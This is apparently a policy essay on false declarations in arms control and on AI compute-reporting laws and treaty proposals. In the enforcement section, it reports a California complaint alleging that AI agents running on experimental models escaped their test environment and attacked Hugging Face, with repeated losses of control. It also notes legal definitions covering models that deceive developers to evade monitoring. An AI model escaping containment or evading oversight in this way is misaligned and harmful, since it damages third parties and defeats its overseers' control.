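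Records of the destruction were poor. Even with control of the country, the Iraq Survey Group could not document that Iraq had destroyed all of its bulk biological agent. Iraq probably could not have proved this in December 2002, even if its officials had been completely honest. Iraq was itself to blame, because Resolution 687 required it to destroy its weapons under international supervision. It destroyed them in secret instead, and so lost the best evidence that they were gone.

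The declaration was still incomplete, and missing old records were only part of the reason. In June 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, gave American officials documents and centrifuge parts that he had buried in his garden in 1991. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to declare such parts. If inspectors had dug them up in January 2003, the discovery would have proved that the declaration left something out, but many governments would have taken it as proof that Iraq had an active nuclear programme, which it did not.

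### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had a strong interest in proving that its weapons were gone, since sanctions were ruining its economy and later the government itself was at risk. Yet its officials behaved as if they had something to hide. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) attributes this behavior to the lack of a good option, since both further revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

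Suppose that in 1996 an official found a file showing that Iraq had once made more nerve agent than it had declared and had since destroyed it all. If he handed the file over, he would prove that the last "complete" disclosure was false. The inspectors would ask what else was missing, and governments that wanted to end sanctions would find it harder to defend Iraq. If he kept the file, sanctions would continue because the inspectors' figures would still not add up, but he would at least avoid an immediate scandal.

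Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that Iraqi leaders tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew. This was a sensible way to limit the damage from each admission, but it made later denials less believable. Inspectors learned that Iraq told the truth only when caught, so they had no reason to believe its denials when they had found nothing. An admission such as the one about biological weapons in 1995 also showed them that another earlier declaration had been false.

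Iraq's dilemma was worse in the months before the war. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer argues that admitting to more past deception would have strengthened the case for an invasion. Resolution 1441 added to the problem by holding Iraq in breach for its past conduct while requiring a full account of that conduct. Whether an amnesty for such admissions would have helped is a question about how to set the consequences for deception.

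Saddam Hussein also had trouble getting his own officials to obey. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, describes Iraqi officials who kept acting suspiciously even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a superior can't fully monitor or control subordinates. A scientist who had hidden papers on earlier instructions might reasonably have wondered whether he would be punished for producing them. The state was still responsible for the omission, even though it might reveal little about what Saddam intended.

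According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq also behaved this way because Saddam Hussein did not want to look weak to Iran. None of these explanations excuses Iraq's false declarations, but they show that a government without weapons could have had several reasons to make them.

### From the breach to the weapons

How much a false declaration reveals depends on how often a state without weapons would also file one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let W mean that the state has weapons and F that its declaration is false. Then:

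P(W given F) = P(F given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(F given W) × P(W) + P(F given not W) × P(not W)]

P(W), often called the prior, is the probability of weapons before anyone reads the declaration. Suppose it is 50%, and that a state with weapons files a false declaration 95% of the time, since it is unlikely to list them. If a state without weapons files a false declaration only 5% of the time, a false declaration raises the probability of weapons to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.025), or 95%. If a state without weapons files one 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.3), or about 61%.

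The same calculation can be done with 200 hypothetical states, 100 of which have weapons. Of those 100, 95 file false declarations. If 5 of the 100 states without weapons also do, then 95 of the 100 states with false declarations have weapons. If 60 do, the figure is 95 out of 155, or about 61%. Each false declaration is certainly a breach in both cases, but in the second it is weak evidence of weapons.

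Nobody can measure the 60% directly, and the figures here are only illustrative. But the cheater's dilemma, missing records and disobedient officials all suggest that the rate was high for a country like Iraq. The Foreign Office recognised the problem in December 2002, when it advised that much would depend on whether incidents showed deliberate non-cooperation "rather than inefficiency or confusion". The table shows the probability that a state has weapons after it makes a false declaration, for different priors and rates of false declarations among states without weapons. The rate for states with weapons stays at 95%.

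| Rate among states without weapons | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| 60% | 15% | 61% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 51% | 90% |

The right-hand column resembles the American position. A government that is 90% sure of the weapons before the declaration ends up 93% sure if the rate is 60%. It may sincerely feel that the declaration confirmed its belief, though it would have been nearly as certain without it. France and Russia could accept that Iraq's cooperation was not "yet fully satisfactory", as they wrote in a February 2003 memorandum, and still maintain that there was no evidence it had weapons.

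Iraq's repeated false declarations count as separate evidence only to the extent that they had separate causes. With the 60% rate and a prior of 50%, five false declarations would raise the probability to about 91% if they were independent. If the same missing records caused all five, the last four would add nothing and the probability would stay at 61%. Much of the December 2002 declaration repeated earlier ones, and the gaps it repeated were much weaker evidence than new gaps would have been. ElBaradei reported that the declaration gave no new information on "certain questions that have been outstanding since 1998", a passage that Powell quoted to the Council and the Acronym Institute reproduces.

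The strength of the evidence also depends on what was omitted. A country that has disarmed may well lack records of what it destroyed in 1991, so missing records do little to distinguish it from one that has not disarmed. It would have far less reason to hide a recent purchase of uranium. The Foreign Office gave the example of a receipt for yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which would clearly point to a concealed programme if Iraq could not explain it. The 5% rate is more accurate for an omission of that kind.

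Inspections can then test the suspicion that a false declaration raises. Suppose that 900 inspections would miss a hidden arsenal 40% of the time, and would find nothing in a country without weapons. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of weapons falls from 61% to about 39%. If the suspected stock is small enough to fit in a refrigerator, as a biological agent might be, the inspectors could miss it 80% of the time, and the probability would fall only to 56%.

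## Setting the consequences: penalties, corrections and the incentive to confess

After a body such as the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, governments have to choose a response. A response that is too weak gives other states little reason to declare honestly, but one that is too harsh can frighten a state that wants to correct an old lie, as happened in Iraq.

Ifft puts incomplete or incorrect data in the mildest of three classes of violation, along with missed deadlines and unpaid dues. Violations in the second class have little substantive effect but become politically important, and those in the gravest could alter a military balance. A false declaration can fall into any of the three, depending on what it left out. Ifft warns that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. But he thinks governments have been too relaxed about small violations,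 since many states fail to file the declarations they owe.

### The range of responses

The mildest formal response is to demand a correction. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to complete its chemical weapons declaration. When Syria did not, the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights.

A verifier can also refer the case to a body with more power. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in 2003, but Ifft noted that the Council had still done nothing two years later. It imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, in response to North Korea's nuclear test rather than the referral.

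Iran's first UN sanctions were more closely tied to a finding of non-compliance. In July 2006, five months after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran did not stop, and the Council imposed sanctions in December. The most extreme response is force, as in the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The harsher responses have not relied on a false declaration alone. Syria lost its vote partly because it had used chemical weapons, the Security Council punished Iran for continuing to enrich uranium, and advocates of invading Iraq also cited its failure to cooperate. These cases can't show how governments would punish a state whose only breach was an omission from its declaration.

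The accuser's own interests can also affect how hard it pursues a violation. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Krasnoyarsk radar had so little military value that the United States did not need to do anything to offset it. The Reagan administration still pursued the matter hard. The violation raised fair questions about other Soviet promises, but the charge also helped the administration answer critics of its own missile defence plan, which was incompatible with the treaty the radar violated.

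### What the finding against Iran caused

Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's finding of 12 June 2025, but the finding did not prompt the attack. It did not authorise force, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public.

UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025 by a separate route. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, had lifted the earlier sanctions but let any participant in the deal complain of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August about Iran's breaches of the deal, including its stock of enriched uranium, rather than its old undeclared sites. Their right to complain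 was due to expire in October, which explains the timing better than the board's finding does. Iran's treatment of inspectors did play a part, because the three countries had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks.

This procedure, known as snapback, prevented Russia from vetoing sanctions on Iran, as it normally could in the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, the Council had to pass a resolution to stop the sanctions, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution. Russia and China called the use of snapback invalid, but they could not block it in the Council. A treaty could use the same procedure for false declarations, with a penalty that begins on a fixed date unless the members vote to stop it, but one hostile government could then trigger the penalty over a minor omission.

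Iran's limits on inspections also have more than one cause. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. On 9 September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed another resolution, which urged Iran to comply. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution, but *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out.

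A year later Iran was still refusing to discuss inspections, citing American military threats. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% since June 2025, although under its guidelines it should do so every month. The agency knows less about Iran than it did before the finding, mostly because of the war.

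Iran retaliated directly for the finding by announcing the plant at Isfahan. A verifier that relies on a state's cooperation has to take into account that the state can respond to an accusation by cooperating less.

### Syria's chemical declaration

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. To avoid this, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and declared its weapons. It claimed to have them at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026).

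The declaration led to a good deal of disarmament. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria had declared and shipped out in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the inspectors found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. Syria amended it many times, and the OPCW still could not confirm that it was accurate and complete. From 2014 the inspectors recorded 26 outstanding issues and resolved only seven. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the other 19 involved "large quantities" of possibly undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

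The July 2020 demand followed an investigation into three chemical attacks in March 2017. It gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this by the deadline.

On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend several of Syria's rights, including its vote. The Oman Observer reports that the French motion cited both the 2017 attacks and the failure to declare. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday, but Reuters (2026) describes it as "largely symbolic". Syria could recover its rights only by completing every measure the 2020 decision required. It completed none of them between the vote and December 2024, when rebels overthrew Assad.

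The new government let the inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. They had information that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in chemical weapons work. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reports that samples from one site contained traces of nerve agents. Barrels buried at one location held two chemical warfare agents or their remains. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents.

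In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared sites in northern and central Syria and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The British delegate at the Security Council called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame. The type of rocket does not establish when Syria made these ones, but Syria had to declare any chemical weapons it possessed. The finds therefore show that the declaration was false, whether Syria had hidden the rockets in 2013 or made them later.

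The search has had setbacks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after inspectors learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW also withdrew its staff for some weeks in spring 2026 because of the security situation in the region.

Syria amended its declaration again on 15 June 2026. On 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. DW reports that the decision had 67 sponsors. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). L'Orient Today notes that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The IAEA has since revealed that the Assad government also failed to report nuclear material, according to UN News' *Security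 Council LIVE* (2026).

Syria got its vote back before it had fully met the conditions set in 2021. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The members had made this possible in November 2025 by allowing the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". That decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), also states that it sets no precedent.

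The members were probably right to relax the test. The remaining issues could take years to settle, and keeping the penalty would have punished the people who were exposing the old government's lies. But another government under suspension may now expect the members to relax its conditions too, whatever they wrote about precedent.

The suspension seems to have achieved little. Assad's government ignored it, and the disclosures came because rebels removed him. The new government may have cooperated a little more readily because it wanted the vote back, but it also had much stronger reasons, such as gaining foreign goodwill and documenting its predecessor's crimes.

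### When it pays to confess

Economists have studied the same choice between admitting and hiding a violation in areas such as pollution control. In the simplest version, a violator who weighs only costs will confess if:

r < p × F

Here r is the cost of admitting the violation, p is the chance that the verifier will otherwise discover it, and F is the cost if that happens. Suppose a government thinks it has a 25% chance of being caught and would then lose $400 million to sanctions. Its expected cost of hiding the violation is $100 million. It should confess if confessing would cost $80 million, and keep quiet if confessing would cost $150 million.

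Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that an enforcer can set the penalty for confessing just below the expected cost of hiding, which is $100 million in the example. Violators then confess, and the enforcer does not have to spend money investigating them. Breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, because a violator still expects to lose about $100 million.

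Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, found that self-reporting lets the regulator carry out fewer audits but requires it to impose penalties more often, because everyone who confesses is penalized. This matters little if the penalty is a fine, which is cheap to collect, but more if it is a trade sanction, which also hurts the countries that impose it.

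For treaties, the simple inequality leaves out something important. A state that confesses usually has to give up whatever it was hiding. If v is the value of the hidden thing to the state, and the state loses it either by confessing or by being caught, it will confess if:

r + v < p × (F + v)

Suppose the government in the example has a secret plant worth $60 million to it. Hiding the plant has an expected cost of 25% of $460 million, or $115 million. Confessing costs the $60 million plant plus the penalty, so the government will confess only if the penalty is below $55 million. If the plant is worth $200 million, hiding it has an expected cost of $150 million. Confessing would cost $200 million even with a full pardon, so other governments would have to offer more than $50 million in benefits to induce a confession.

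Better detection can change this. If the chance of discovery rises from 25% to 50%, hiding the $200 million plant costs $300 million on average, and the government will confess even if the penalty for a confessed breach is as high as $100 million. A larger penalty for concealment would also help, but only if the government believes that others will impose it. If a friendly state is likely to veto the penalty, F is in effect much smaller than its stated amount.

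Assad's choice looks rational on these terms. Declaring the sarin would have meant giving up a weapon he valued and helping investigators link his forces to the attacks. The penalty for hiding it was the loss of Syria's vote at the OPCW. The new government had no wish to keep the weapons and could blame any omission on Assad, so it had very little to lose by confessing.

The calculation also assumes that officials carry out their government's decision to confess, which some in Iraq did not.

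### Correction windows

Treaties can make it easier for states to confess by letting them correct a declaration without penalty. This suits old violations as well as honest mistakes. A one-year grace period at the start of a new treaty, for example, would let a government report what its predecessors did before the new rule existed.

If the free correction never expires, though, a state caught cheating loses no more than it would have by confessing, so F is zero. The state in the example would certainly lose its $200 million plant by confessing but has only a 25% chance of losing it by waiting, so it will always wait.

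The treaty can deal with this by ending the right to correct a declaration without penalty once the verifier asks about the item. The United States Environmental Protection Agency has applied a similar rule to companies since it developed its audit policy in the 1980s and 1990s. Under the 2000 version, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it and corrects it. But it must report before the government or someone else would have found the violation anyway, and the agency can still recover what the company gained from it.

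A state that cheats can still make a partial confession. Suppose it has ten undeclared sites and suspects that inspectors are about to discover two. It reports those two, receives a pardon for them and keeps the other eight. The admission might also make inspectors less suspicious of the rest. To prevent this, the treaty could make the pardon conditional on a complete account. If inspectors later found a third site, the state would face the full penalty for all three.

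If the pardon lapsed whenever more evidence of a violation emerged, it could bring back the cheater's dilemma. An official who found a forgotten file after the first confession would be afraid to hand it over, because doing so would cancel the pardon. The pardon should therefore lapse only when the verifier finds the new evidence, not when the state volunteers it.

Ifft suggests borrowing from civil cases, in which a party can agree to stop doing something without admitting guilt. Under a treaty that did the same, a corrected declaration would show that the earlier one was wrong, but the state would not have to say whether anyone had lied. That would make coming forward less politically damaging, though the verifier might learn less about who hid the item and how.

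### Libya's disclosures of 2003

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up far more than inspectors had found. In March 2003 his government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then admitted inspectors and surrendered nuclear weapon drawings it had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

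In the inequality, the ship's seizure raised the chance of discovery. Confession also brought large benefits. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, and the IAEA's board praised Libya's cooperation while finding it in non-compliance. The nuclear programme was probably worth little to Gaddafi by then, since Libya had struggled to make the equipment work. Historians disagree about how much each of these factors mattered, and about whether the invasion of Iraq frightened him. The talks had begun months before the ship was seized, so the seizure can't have prompted them.

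Unlike Assad, Gaddafi had something to gain from honesty, but his account was also incomplete. Libya's 2004 chemical declaration omitted the mustard-filled shells and bombs that the country declared in 2011, after his fall. Other governments had rewarded Libya for a full confession without being able to tell whether it had left anything out. They were still better off, because Libya had given up its nuclear programme.

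Gaddafi's fall probably made later confessions harder to obtain. In 2011 Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country open to attack. The intervention was a response to Gaddafi's violence against his own people and had nothing to do with his old weapons. But a government deciding whether to confess will consider its safety afterwards as well as the penalty, and no treaty body can promise to keep it safe.

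### The Al Capone objection

In 1931 a jury convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion, and he was sentenced to eleven years in prison. The government could not convict him of the crimes that had made him notorious. Punishing a state for a false declaration when other states suspect it of building a bomb looks like the same tactic.

Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, argue that such prosecutions do harm even if the defendant deserves no sympathy. The public learns from a criminal charge what the authorities think the person did, and other criminals learn what to avoid. Convicting a gangster of tax evasion makes both harder to learn. Other gangsters may conclude that they should pay their taxes. Voters also find it harder to judge whether prosecutors are dealing with organised crime, because the record shows only a tax case.

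The obvious reply is that a lesser charge the authorities can prove is better than none. Capone did evade his taxes, and he went to prison for it. Likewise, a state that omits a plant from its declaration has broken a real obligation. Ignoring the omission because nobody can prove the state has a weapons programme would make the duty to declare worthless.

A better reply is that a declaration is much more closely connected to the suspected offence than a tax return is. A gangster can pay his taxes and go on running his business, but a state that declares all its plants no longer has any secret ones, and inspectors can visit them. Charging Capone with tax evasion blurred the message by teaching gangsters to pay their taxes, whereas punishing a false declaration teaches states to declare their plants, which is what the verifier wants. The charge can also specify what the state hid. A finding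 that Syria failed to declare a reactor gives the public a fairly good idea of the danger, even though it leaves Syria's purpose open.

The objection is partly right. A verifier may settle for proving a false declaration and stop looking for evidence of a banned programme, much as the IAEA stopped asking about Lavisan-Shian once it had accounted for the uranium. Governments may also base the penalty on the violation they suspect, and so punish a state for a weapons programme nobody has proved. Capone was sentenced under a tax law that set a maximum sentence, whereas most arms control treaties set no maximum penalty for a false declaration. A treaty could set one based on the quantity omitted and the steps taken to conceal it, and allow heavier punishment only with proof that the state broke the ban itself.

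## What AI developers and states must declare

As of December 2026, no treaty in force appears to require states to declare the AI models they train. The European Union and a few American states have AI reporting laws, but these apply to companies, and only the EU's requires them to report that a model has passed a given amount of training.

The laws define their scope mainly by the amount of computing used in training, the process of adjusting a model's numerical parameters until it performs well on its data. Engineers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and the California and New York threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

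### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose risks to society at large once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until the run is over to report it. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody reported, it can classify the model as posing such risks.

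Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company has broken the act's rules or, as a separate ground, if it has "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company could therefore manage its model's risks as the act requires and still be fined for understating the compute used to train it. Because the clause includes "incomplete" information, it covers omissions as well as false statements.

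The clause follows a reference to the Commission's formal requests for information, so it probably applies only to answers to those requests. If so, the Commission would have to treat a false first notification as a breach of the duty to notify, which carries the same maximum fine. Either way, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which an ordinary treaty duty to declare doesn't require.

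Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. But the act covers models that companies offer on the EU market, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could train a purely military model of any size without notifying the Commission.

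### False statements under American state law

California passed the first of the American laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

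A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report on that model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. But it doesn't have to disclose that it is training a model, how much compute it is using or where its computers are.

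A company could therefore train a powerful model, use it only internally and have no legal duty to tell the public. The state might learn of the model from the internal summaries, but a company that never assessed the model would have nothing to summarise. Failing to assess it would probably breach the company's own framework, but the state would have to discover the model to prove the breach.

SB 53's false-statement clause bars any developer above the compute threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which protects a careful company that makes an honest mistake but not one that makes a sincere but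 careless claim.

The penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced by Public.Law), lets the Attorney General sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. It lists four grounds: failing to publish or submit a "compliant document", making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. A company that skips a safety test its framework requires and then claims to have run it could be liable for both. The first ground also covers some omissions, because a report that leaves out a required item isn't compliant and the good-faith exception protects only statements.

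The clause mentions only large developers. A start-up with rich investors and little revenue could train a model above the threshold and lie about its dangers. It would break the ban but owe no penalty under this clause.

New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same false-statement clause. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect, so nobody can have violated it yet.

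New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. If the statement contains false information, the state can, after a hearing, charge the company $1,000 a day until it corrects the statement, in addition to any other penalty. This clause has no good-faith exception, so it is closer than the others to an ordinary treaty duty to declare. But the statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The daily charge adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

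The state office that receives these statements can require further information, so it could presumably ask for a list of training runs without a new law. But the list would not cover a government's own models, because the act defines a developer as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law bans materially false statements, with a good-faith exception, and its penalties match New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so someone outside the company can compare its statements with its records.

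### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a company under any of these false-statement clauses. Two disputes in California have involved closely related issues.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model.

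SB 53 lets each company write the framework by which the state will judge it. A vague framework makes it harder to prove that the company breached it or lied about complying.

California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 over a more serious incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and according to the complaint OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state contends that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring. It sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

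According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents. SB 53 may not have required it to report most of them. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could leave out any incident that met none of the law's definitions without breaking the reporting duty.

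Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law relies on companies to disclose what they know and gives public bodies the power to check those disclosures. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition of these incidents would help, and would also make more omissions subject to the penalty clause.

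### Proposals for a treaty

A treaty on AI training would have to cover governments' own projects, which the domestic laws largely leave out. The most detailed draft comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to build AI far more capable than humans. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including those by companies in their territory. The agreement would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

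The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Having an undeclared cluster of that size would break the agreement even if its owner used it only to forecast the weather. Likewise, a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful unless the state failed to report it.

The limits on clusters and on training work together. A cluster of 16 chips is just small enough to escape declaration. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second, it would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a training run must be reported, and about five years to reach 10^24, where it is forbidden.

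An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) by Scher and Thiergart, analyses three example policy goals and ways to verify each. It focuses on what states could check about each other's AI work and does not draft a reporting duty, so it leaves open how the law would treat an omission.

Governments have proposed much less. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Under one, developers would be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and "quick to report incidents". Under another, independent experts would be able to check how developers manage those risks.

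The announcement does not mention declaring chips, clusters or training runs. It also gives no size threshold for the duty, no deadline for reporting an incident and no consequence for failing to report one. A duty to be open about what one knows would also be hard to enforce, because a verifier would have to prove what the developer knew. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, plans to publish proposed international standards, which might supply some of the missing detail.

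The Compact's membership may matter more than its wording. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading models, so a declaration duty that bound neither country would cover few of the training runs that worry people most.

### What counts as one training run

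Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but it isn't always clear where one training run ends and another begins. A developer usually trains a base model on a huge body of text and then trains it further on particular skills. If only the base run counted toward the threshold, a company could stop that run just below it and do the rest of the training under another name.

California and New York prevent this by adding the compute of the original run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and updates it every month with another 2 × 10^24. The total reaches 10^26 after five updates, and the sixth takes it over the threshold. That routine update brings the model under the law, although it may change the model no more than any of the previous five did.

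The two states' rule counts compute separately for each model, so a company's total training can pass the threshold while each model stays below it. Suppose the company makes two specialised versions of the base model, each with a further 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each version comes to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but all the training together has used 1.02 × 10^26. If the company later combines the two versions into one model, the statutes don't make clear whether it should count the base run plus both branches.

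A developer may not even know its starting figure. Many companies build on models that someone else trained and released. A common rule of thumb for estimating the compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which a model trains. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 40 trillion takes about 9.6 × 10^25. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but its maker may have kept the number of tokens secret. If a company then adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total would be well below California's threshold in the first case and just above it in the second. A company that underestimates the number of tokens may therefore overlook its reporting duties without meaning to hide anything.

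The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different test for companies that modify another company's model. Such a company generally takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This spares companies that make small changes, but several companies could modify the same model in turn, each staying below a third, and together improve it a great deal.

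Developers also use large models to write training material for smaller ones. The small model's own training may take only 10^24 FLOP, even if the large model used 5 × 10^25 to produce the material. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate this material toward the small model's total. The American statutes don't mention this compute, so a developer in California could argue that its small model is far below the threshold.

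SB 53 accounts for some of these difficulties. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. A treaty's definitions would need to meet both tests, because inspectors can't prove that a state wrongly omitted a run if the two sides count its compute differently.

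### Why a compute threshold ages

Even a clearly defined threshold becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate reflects cheaper computing as well as better models, and its examples concern the cost of answering questions, so the training compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen more slowly.

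The table shows how much training compute would match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today, if the requirement fell threefold or 13-fold a year.

| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | 13-fold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^21 |

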